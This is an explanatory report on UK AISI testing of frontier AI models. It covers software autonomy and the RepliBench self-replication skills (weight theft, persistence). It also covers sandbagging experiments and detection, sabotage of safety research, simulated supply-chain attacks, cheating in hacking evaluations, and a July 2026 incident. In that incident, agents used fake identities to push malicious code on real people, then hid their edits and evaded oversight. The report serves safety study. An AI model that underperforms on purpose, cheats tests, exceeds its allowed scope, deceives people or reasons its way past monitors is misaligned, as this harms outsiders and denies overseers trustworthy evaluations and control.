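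These incidents do not confirm that criminals can do what the Astra models did, because they involve familiar weaknesses, and Zero Energy tested what happens after an organisation has removed most of them. For a company with poor security, the attacks already under way are a more urgent reason to act. Zero Energy matters more to organisations that have done the basics well, because it suggests that good configuration may no longer be enough unless someone is also watching the network and ready to respond.

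## Software autonomy, self-replication and deliberate underperformance

The models that broke into Zero Energy worked for hours without human guidance. AISI also tests this ability outside hacking, mainly with software tasks, and tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. These tests measure what models can do when instructed rather than what they would do on their own, but a model that deliberately did badly on a test would make its score misleading.

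### Software tasks

In May 2024 AISI gave some of its anonymous models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and sorted them by how long a human expert would need. Short tasks, such as repairing a fault on a Linux computer, would take less than an hour, and long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. The Purple and Blue models completed 20% to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, though some models reached early milestones. The Green model completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and AISI's post is inconsistent about whether Green attempted any long ones.

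On short tasks, the models often made small errors, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they started with good plans but then tested their work too little or left early mistakes uncorrected. They sometimes treated unfinished steps as finished.

By the end of 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 67% of its attempts at AISI's software tasks, and o1 succeeded in 50%. An expert would need less than an hour for five of the six kinds of task in that set. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also gives results for tasks that take an hour or more, where Sonnet averaged 22% and o1 12%. Those averages cover only three kinds of task, and nearly all of Sonnet's 22% comes from one of them. Sonnet succeeded in 60% of its attempts to build a fake version of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys, 5% of its attempts to fix a faulty machine-learning program,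 and none of its attempts at a six-hour data-cleaning task.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers a longer period, says that in late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the zero from May 2024, which was for "long" tasks, then defined as taking more than four hours. A model that completes 40% of hour-long tasks may still fail nearly all of those that take a day.

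The tasks were also "well-scoped", so the model knew what it had to produce. Much real software work begins with an unclear request, and the 40% figure is little evidence of how models handle that. The human times were experts' estimates rather than measurements. Both problems make it harder to say what share of a programmer's job the models could do, though neither gives much reason to doubt an eightfold rise in under two years.

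### How scaffolds and token budgets change the scores

AISI compared how the strongest model of the day performed on SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering problems, with a basic scaffold and with the best scaffold that outside developers had built for it. The strongest model always did better with the outside developers' scaffold. The gap was largest in late 2024, when that scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. AISI does not make clear whether that means percentage points or a relative increase.

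Until then, a new model with a basic scaffold had never matched the previous generation's best agent, so testing a new model with only basic tools could have produced a lower score than people were already getting from its predecessor. By 2025, the gap between models with basic scaffolds and the best agents had narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less, whether the best agents were running out of problems to solve, or whether developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

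In May 2024, AISI tested its scaffold on GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants. The scaffold scored 25%, while the best published one scored 32%. The early results therefore probably understate what the models could have done, though not by enough to turn complete failure on long tasks into frequent success.

Models perform better on software tasks when they have a larger token budget, as they do on hacking tasks. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two public sets of software tasks. The models in that study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. On one set, scores kept rising even at ten times the budget usually reported for public tests. AISI also pointed to MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used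 up to a billion tokens on that test and made progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

The 40% figure therefore comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. AISI did not publish an updated figure for the same hour-long tasks with these results, so the size of the improvement on those tasks is unknown.

### RepliBench

A model that could copy itself across the internet might be very difficult to shut down. In spring 2025 AISI introduced *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills this would require. It works backwards from self-replication, splitting it into four abilities and each of those into smaller ones. Two of the four concern a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it) and the computing power, or "compute", to run it on.

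| Ability | What the model must do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or compute to run new copies | Open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new machines | Create a working copy that can do the same task again |
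| Persistence | Keep its access and avoid coming back under human control | Set up a system that controls a network of machines |

The result was 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. The post gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. AISI ran the tests in isolated environments and, where it could, replaced banks, cloud companies and other outside services with simulations.

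AISI first tested seven frontier models. The best one had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of the tasks in nine families. Models could navigate cloud providers' websites and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed an identity check that required a convincing photograph of a fake ID. AISI expected this to change soon because better image generators had come out after it ran the tests.

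The *Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The report does not explain why it uses these 11. It says they cover weights, compute, replication and persistence but does not mention money, so the trend may leave out obstacles such as the identity check. If the other nine evaluations are harder on average, the success rate across all 20 would be lower.

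### Why 60% on the parts is not 60% on the whole

As on a cyber range, a model replicating itself in the real world would have to get through every stage in sequence, and without anyone stopping it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has a 60% chance at each of the four stages and gets one try at each. Suppose also that the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. Its chance of completing all four is then:

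0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Uneven abilities make this worse. AISI found that the best models of 2025 did well at obtaining money and compute but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. If the chances of success at four steps were 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the chance of completing the whole chain would fall to about 9%.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, and the true chance of completing the whole chain could be higher or lower than it implies. It could be higher because a model that can steal well-protected weights is probably good at setting up servers too. It could be lower because a model that rushes through an early stage may leave traces that get it caught later. Without assuming independence, a 60% chance at each stage is compatible with anything from 0% to 60% for the whole chain.

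Retries can matter even more. If the model could try each stage three times, and each try were independent, its chance of passing a stage would rise to about 94% and its chance of completing the chain to about 77%. Independent retries are plausible for opening a cloud account, where failing has little consequence. They are much less plausible for stealing weights, because a failed attempt could alert the company that holds them.

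All of these figures are also based on the assumption that the real stages are as easy as AISI's simplified versions. AISI therefore cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

RepliBench provides better evidence that a model can't replicate autonomously than that it can. In AISI's words, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". That was a fairly safe argument in early 2023, when models failed almost all the tasks. It gets weaker with each task that models learn to do, even though the scores don't show that they can carry out the whole process.

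The 60% figure is also out of date. It describes models from summer 2025, and the hacking results alone make it likely that the best models of late 2026 would score higher, because RepliBench requires breaking into machines and keeping access to them. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that models could often break out of isolated test environments that had common configuration errors, although none solved the hardest scenarios. There are no newer RepliBench scores in the titles on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026, but results could have appeared later or elsewhere, such as in companies' reports on their own models.

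### Models that underperform when told to

Some failures on RepliBench had little to do with ability, so a low score does not always mean that a model was unable to do a task. A few models reported that they had finished a task without taking any action. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is the most worrying version of this problem. A developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may release the model without adequate safeguards.

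Models can deliberately underperform when told to. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a July 2025 update by Bloom and Cooney on work by AISI staff, reports experiments with two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, gave wrong answers when the researchers told it to imitate a much weaker model, and its written reasoning rarely showed obvious signs that the mistakes were deliberate. The researchers had expected that only larger models could be this subtle.

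When the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was told to hide its abilities on a set of 78 hacking tasks, its success rate fell from 46% to 26%. Sometimes it submitted a plainly fake answer. More often it was less blatant, for example writing a made-up answer to a file, then later reading the file and submitting its contents. Neither model was close to the frontier in 2025, so sandbagging does not require exceptional ability. But both were told to do badly, so the experiments provide no evidence that a model would do so for reasons of its own.

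### The search for unprompted sandbagging

AISI used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check 2,700 transcripts of its own agent tests from January to March 2025 for signs of deliberate underperformance. The model flagged 12 transcripts, but AISI staff checked them by hand and judged them all to be false alarms. Staff did confirm two cases in which a model recognised that it was in a test, and three refusals.

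To find out how much sandbagging the reader would miss, the researchers made about 100 test transcripts, some from models told to underperform. The reader caught 84% of the sandbagging. If it did equally well on the real transcripts, finding no cases in 2,700 would imply, with 95% confidence, that sandbagging occurred in fewer than about one in 750 runs of this kind.

The 84% comes from unusually easy cases, because the instructions told the models to be explicit about the flaws they introduced and to leave notes on their strategy. A model hiding its sandbagging would do neither. The estimate of one in 750 therefore applies only to models that write down what they are doing, and the search sets no limit on how often models sandbag silently.

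UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from December 2025, showed how large that gap could be. One team trained models to underperform under certain conditions, and another tried to identify them. The second team could not do so by reading transcripts, because the trained models imitated weaker ones too closely. Of the ten detection methods tested, further training on correct answers from the test itself was the best at restoring hidden abilities, but it also improved honest models, and outside testers often lack the access to do it.

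The search still deserves some weight. Models that sandbagged on their own would have to work out when and how to do it, and AISI thinks this could make them easier to catch than the models it trained to sandbag. They would also have to underperform on every attempt, because testers often count the best of several and a single honest attempt would reveal the ability. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggests that strategic reasoning may be more likely than ordinary mistakes to show up in what a model writes before it answers. Bloom and Cooney thought it unlikely that the search had missed real cases, but could not rule it out.

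AISI wrote in the *Trends Report* that researchers had yet to detect unprompted sandbagging during evaluations. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues as showing that some models underperform strategically and spontaneously. The disagreement may partly be over what counts as a prompt. In some experiments, models did worse after researchers led them to believe that a high score would result in shutdown or in training to remove the ability. The researchers gave the models a reason to underperform but did not instruct them to. AISI's search covered its routine tests, so it does not show how the same models would have behaved if they had believed that a good score would count against them.

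The transcripts also date from early 2025, before any of the models that completed AISI's simulated networks existed, and no title on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 refers to a repeat of the search. A repeat might be harder to interpret, since AISI expects that more capable models may write down fewer of their intermediate steps.

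## Unsanctioned behaviour in simulations and during tests

AISI also looks for failures of alignment, in which a model does not act as intended or ignores the limits it has been given. A model that underperforms because researchers told it to does not count, since it is following instructions. Some of AISI's evidence comes from experiments designed to look for these failures, and it found the rest while measuring how well models could hack.

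### Alignment and sabotage tests of Claude models

In November 2025 AISI published lessons from alignment tests of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An update in April 2026 covered tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Developers increasingly use models for this research, and a model that secretly sabotaged it could leave faults in later systems undetected.

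Some of the April tests were "continuation" cases, in which the model took over a task partway through. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a second-hand account, reports that Claude Mythos Preview sabotaged the work in 7% of these cases and the other models in 0% to 4%. AISI would have needed well over 400 cases per model for the difference between 7% and 4% to be statistically significant. More troublingly, Mythos Preview's written reasoning did not match its actions in most of its sabotage cases, so someone who monitored only the reasoning could have missed the sabotage.

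The true rates could be higher, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. AISI also measured whether models noticed that they had not written the earlier steps, which could affect what they did next.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested whether OpenAI's model would try this without being asked. The institute gave the model a hard capture-the-flag challenge and a list of the networks it was allowed to attack. The public internet was not on the list, but the model appeared to have access to it. The model also received a summary of earlier work, which said that everything so far had failed but did not suggest a supply-chain attack.

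Everything in the test was simulated. A second model, Claude Opus 5, made up the output of each command, using a testing tool called Petri. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and switched off Astra's safeguards against hacking. It classified how far each run went. The early stages were researching an outside software developer and writing malicious code. The later stages were creating a fake identity, influencing the person who reviews changes to the developer's project, and trying to deliver the code.

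Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to eight models, with slightly different figures for Astra and Sol.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it stopped short |
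|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
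| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met or expected practical difficulties. It might attack more often where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

AISI wrote the scenarios to make this behaviour likely, so the percentages do not estimate how often models attack outsiders in ordinary use. Ambiguity in the instructions accounts for much of the behaviour, but not all of it. In the ten scenarios where Astra had broken the rules most often, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49.

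On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Souly and colleagues designed the test to imitate an agent working alone, so the only reply was an automatic message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. A person could have refused these requests, but Astra also often attacked without asking. The two older OpenAI models never asked.

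In the October comparison, Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. A model may attack more readily when it treats a situation as involving no real person, so Astra's 32% could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. This could also explain part of the gap between Astra's and Sol's attack rates.

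Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour concerning. Astra broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real, and it sometimes attacked a target it had already described as probably real. Some of its evidence of fakery was also wrong. It once argued that a string must be synthetic because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the string did have 64.

OpenAI reported that, in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because AISI looked at one kind of violation in situations chosen to provoke it.

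For Anthropic's newer models, the test may instead understate how often they would attack. They often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which generally leads models not to attack. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. The fall in the attack rate from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors could therefore reflect better alignment or a better ability to spot tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

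### Cheating during hacking tests

AISI's other evidence comes from tests of ability that were not designed to provoke misbehaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of AISI's hacking evaluations. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal in a way the task was not meant to allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

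AISI used a language model to check the full record of each run. Every model it examined had tried to cheat. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the automated check may miss some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large influence on how much it cheats.

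Cheating inflates a score if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI says its staff read transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model got away with cheating in them. The attempts it caught should therefore not have raised its published hacking scores, but it cannot rule out having missed others. Cheating could also lower a score if a model uses up its token budget on a forbidden shortcut, or if testers discard a run that the model could have completed honestly. AISI gives no figure for either effect. Checking for cheating also takes time. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

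Evaluators cannot rely on a model's own account of its behaviour to detect cheating. When AISI questioned models that had cheated, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In one case AISI had misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI published this account on 21 July 2026, four days before a much more serious incident began.

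### The incident disclosed in August 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes events from 25 to 28 July, when AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Each agent had to complete a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

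In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and used several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

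The agent also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code by sending them messages and files. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and material it had left. Because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not all independent, nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this from a clean start.

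AISI's security team discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test soon found the malicious code proposal on GitHub. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the challenge, and nobody had instructed them to deceive people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the conduct, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

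### Criticism of AISI's security, and its response

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argued that testers can easily set models up to attack, and that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own. It recommended restricting internet access as the first line of defence.

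AISI accepted much of this. It said that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In its defence, it pointed out that its own procedures had caught the incident and that many other testers used the same settings. It also stressed that no agent had broken out of its isolated test environment. That is little comfort to the people the agents targeted, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and they could reach those people without breaking out.

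AISI also had more warning than its report suggests. The impossible test described in its July post had already combined a misconfigured task, a persistent model and access to outside services. On 23 July, AISI published lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their agents. Two days later, AISI's agents began acting against outsiders, and no system was monitoring the test as it ran.

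Other testers had similar failures. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic missed one of them in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. The Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, whereas AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests.

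After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and AISI would control that access more tightly. It would monitor tests in real time and be able to flag or block actions outside their scope. It would also design tests assuming that a model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task could be solved as intended.

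*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. AISI said that more security work remained. The pause had lasted about two months, during which the simulated tests of Astra had gone ahead because they could not affect anyone outside.

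### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This may have been an honest mistake. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, removing wording that wrongly described people as simulated and adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it direct questions.

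After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When a further section told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Lack of information is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks. However, users normally set limits in their instructions, and a model might follow those more reliably than a summary of its own work.

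The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also weak. It often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers use Claude to write code. It also argued that a real exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was allowed.

Every invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so limited ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was unsound, but their evidence is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

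Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly acted at odds with their answers: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The incident involved real people, so it cannot be explained by an unconvincing simulation. But it was a single test with unusual conditions, so it cannot establish how common the behaviour is or reliably rank models. The supply-chain simulations included 3,100 runs under similar conditions, which allows models to be compared, but models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation or an alignment test. Together, the incident and the simulations are good evidence that Mythos 5 will attack outsiders to complete a hacking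 task, but much weaker evidence of how often it will do so. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its simulated runs, while only 21% of its real runs included any unsanctioned action.

The incident also makes it harder to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model said its surroundings were fake, since Mythos 5 said this about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from real use. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. False reasoning of this kind can also defeat monitoring. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

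## Experiments on political persuasion

In the July incident, an AI agent used fake identities to try to talk a stranger into accepting malicious code. AISI's largest experiments on how models influence people involve a more ordinary setting, political conversations. In one study, researchers told models to persuade people, and in another they looked at what happens when voters use chatbots to find information.

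### How the persuasion study worked

AISI and researchers from several universities published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in the journal *Science* on 4 December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different people. All were UK adults recruited and paid through Prolific, an online research platform.

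Each participant read a policy, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how much they supported it, how far they agreed that it was a bad idea, and how far they agreed that it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score so that a high score always meant agreement with the policy. Participants then had a written conversation with a model, which had instructions to win them over to a particular position without revealing this goal. They had to exchange at least two messages and could exchange up to ten, and on average they exchanged seven over nine minutes. Afterward, they answered the same three questions again.

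A control group answered the same political questions, but nearly everyone in it chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as cats or working from home. In the first experiment, a fifth of the control group read a non-political message instead. This group's answers show how far people's answers drift when nobody tries to persuade them.

The study's main measure is the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores after the conversation. Suppose both groups start at 50, and afterwards the control group averages 52 and the group that talked with a persuasive model averages 61. The average treatment effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points. The second group's full rise of 11 points would overstate the model's effect, because it includes the two points of ordinary drift also seen in the control group.

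A percentage point here is one point on the 0–100 scale. An effect of nine points is an average, which could come from everyone moving nine points or a tenth of people moving 90, so it does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. It also differs from a 9% increase. The paper's abstract reports relative increases in persuasiveness of up to 51% from training and up to 27% from prompting. A 27% increase on an effect of about eight points is just over two points.

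### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested four possible levers. The table shows how much each one added to the average treatment effect.

| Lever | Comparison | Effect before the change (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Ten times as much computing used in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | With and without a program that picks the most persuasive reply | 7.3 | 2.32 |
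| Training for persuasion, companies' models | The same | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | Told to use facts and evidence, or only to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the user | 8.5 | 0.43 |

Scale means the amount of computing used in a model's main training. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by about one point, while the best version of GPT-4o moved them by nearly 12. Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with about 1.6 more points. The evidence is clearest for the open models, which differed mainly in size because the researchers had used the same method to train them all to hold a conversation. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with a range from −1.18 to 1.85, so the study found no reliable link with scale. AISI's *Trends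 Report* states that persuasiveness rises with scale for both groups, which goes further than the paper does.

The researchers tried two methods of training models to persuade. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which had no clear effect (0.26 points). They also used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and the reward model selected which one to send. This second method worked much better. It made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could use it to build a highly persuasive chatbot without relying on a company that might refuse to help.

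The reward model helped the companies' models much less, perhaps because the replies it chose from were too similar for the choice to matter. But a company's ordinary training can make a large difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to training after the main stage, assuming both versions are the same size. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not disclosed either version's size or what it changed.

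Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The most effective prompt told the model to present new facts and evidence. Prompts to tell stories or appeal to what other people think worked less well. Telling the model to draw out the other person's views before arguing, or to tie the issue to that person's moral values, worked worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Human campaigners use both techniques, but the models may just be bad at them, so the result does not show that the techniques fail when people use them.

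Personalisation had the smallest effect, although many people worry about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's first rating and written explanation. In others, the researchers used details such as age, education and party to train a model or choose its replies. None of these methods added more than one point. The large sample makes this good evidence that personalisation helped only slightly, at least with the kinds of information the researchers supplied.

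The models in the study differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000, and over that range the trend adds more than six points, which is more than any prompt or training method did. The table gives the gain from a tenfold increase in computing, which is an arbitrary unit, so it does not establish that scale matters least apart from personalisation. The comparison is mainly useful for considering future gains, because a better prompt costs nothing while another tenfold increase in computing is very expensive.

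Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive conversations could be if someone combined the levers. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, then measured their actual effect. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was 26.1 points.

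### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive models made many factual claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The number of claims could account for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the experiments produced, and for 75% among the companies' models.

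This is strong evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's length, tone or structure.

A later set of experiments came closer to testing the mechanism directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points in the first experiment. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half on each, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2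 points, and they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits changed more than the number of claims, but participants' ratings fell most for how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were, and about half as much for enjoyment and feeling understood.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For the *Science* study, GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the persuader, 78% of its claims were accurate under other prompts and 62% when it was told to use facts. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

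Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated strongly with the automated ones (0.84). All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this check provides little evidence about whether the automated ratings were equally reliable for other models. The pattern has exceptions. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without making them more persuasive, and larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones.

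False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. There is better evidence from conditions with the same total number of claims, since those with more false claims were not more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material instead.

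In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. If people cannot tell true claims from false ones, accuracy depends on whoever builds the model and writes its instructions.

### How long the effects last

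One month after the first *Science* experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In one set of conversations, the effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2.

The paper calls these changes durable, and it is notable that a nine-minute chat still had an effect of three points a month later. But participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o also moved, by 6.1 points at first and by 3.0 points after a month. The paper's main text emphasises that conversation is much more persuasive than a written message, but its supplementary results show that this was true on the day and hardly true a month later.

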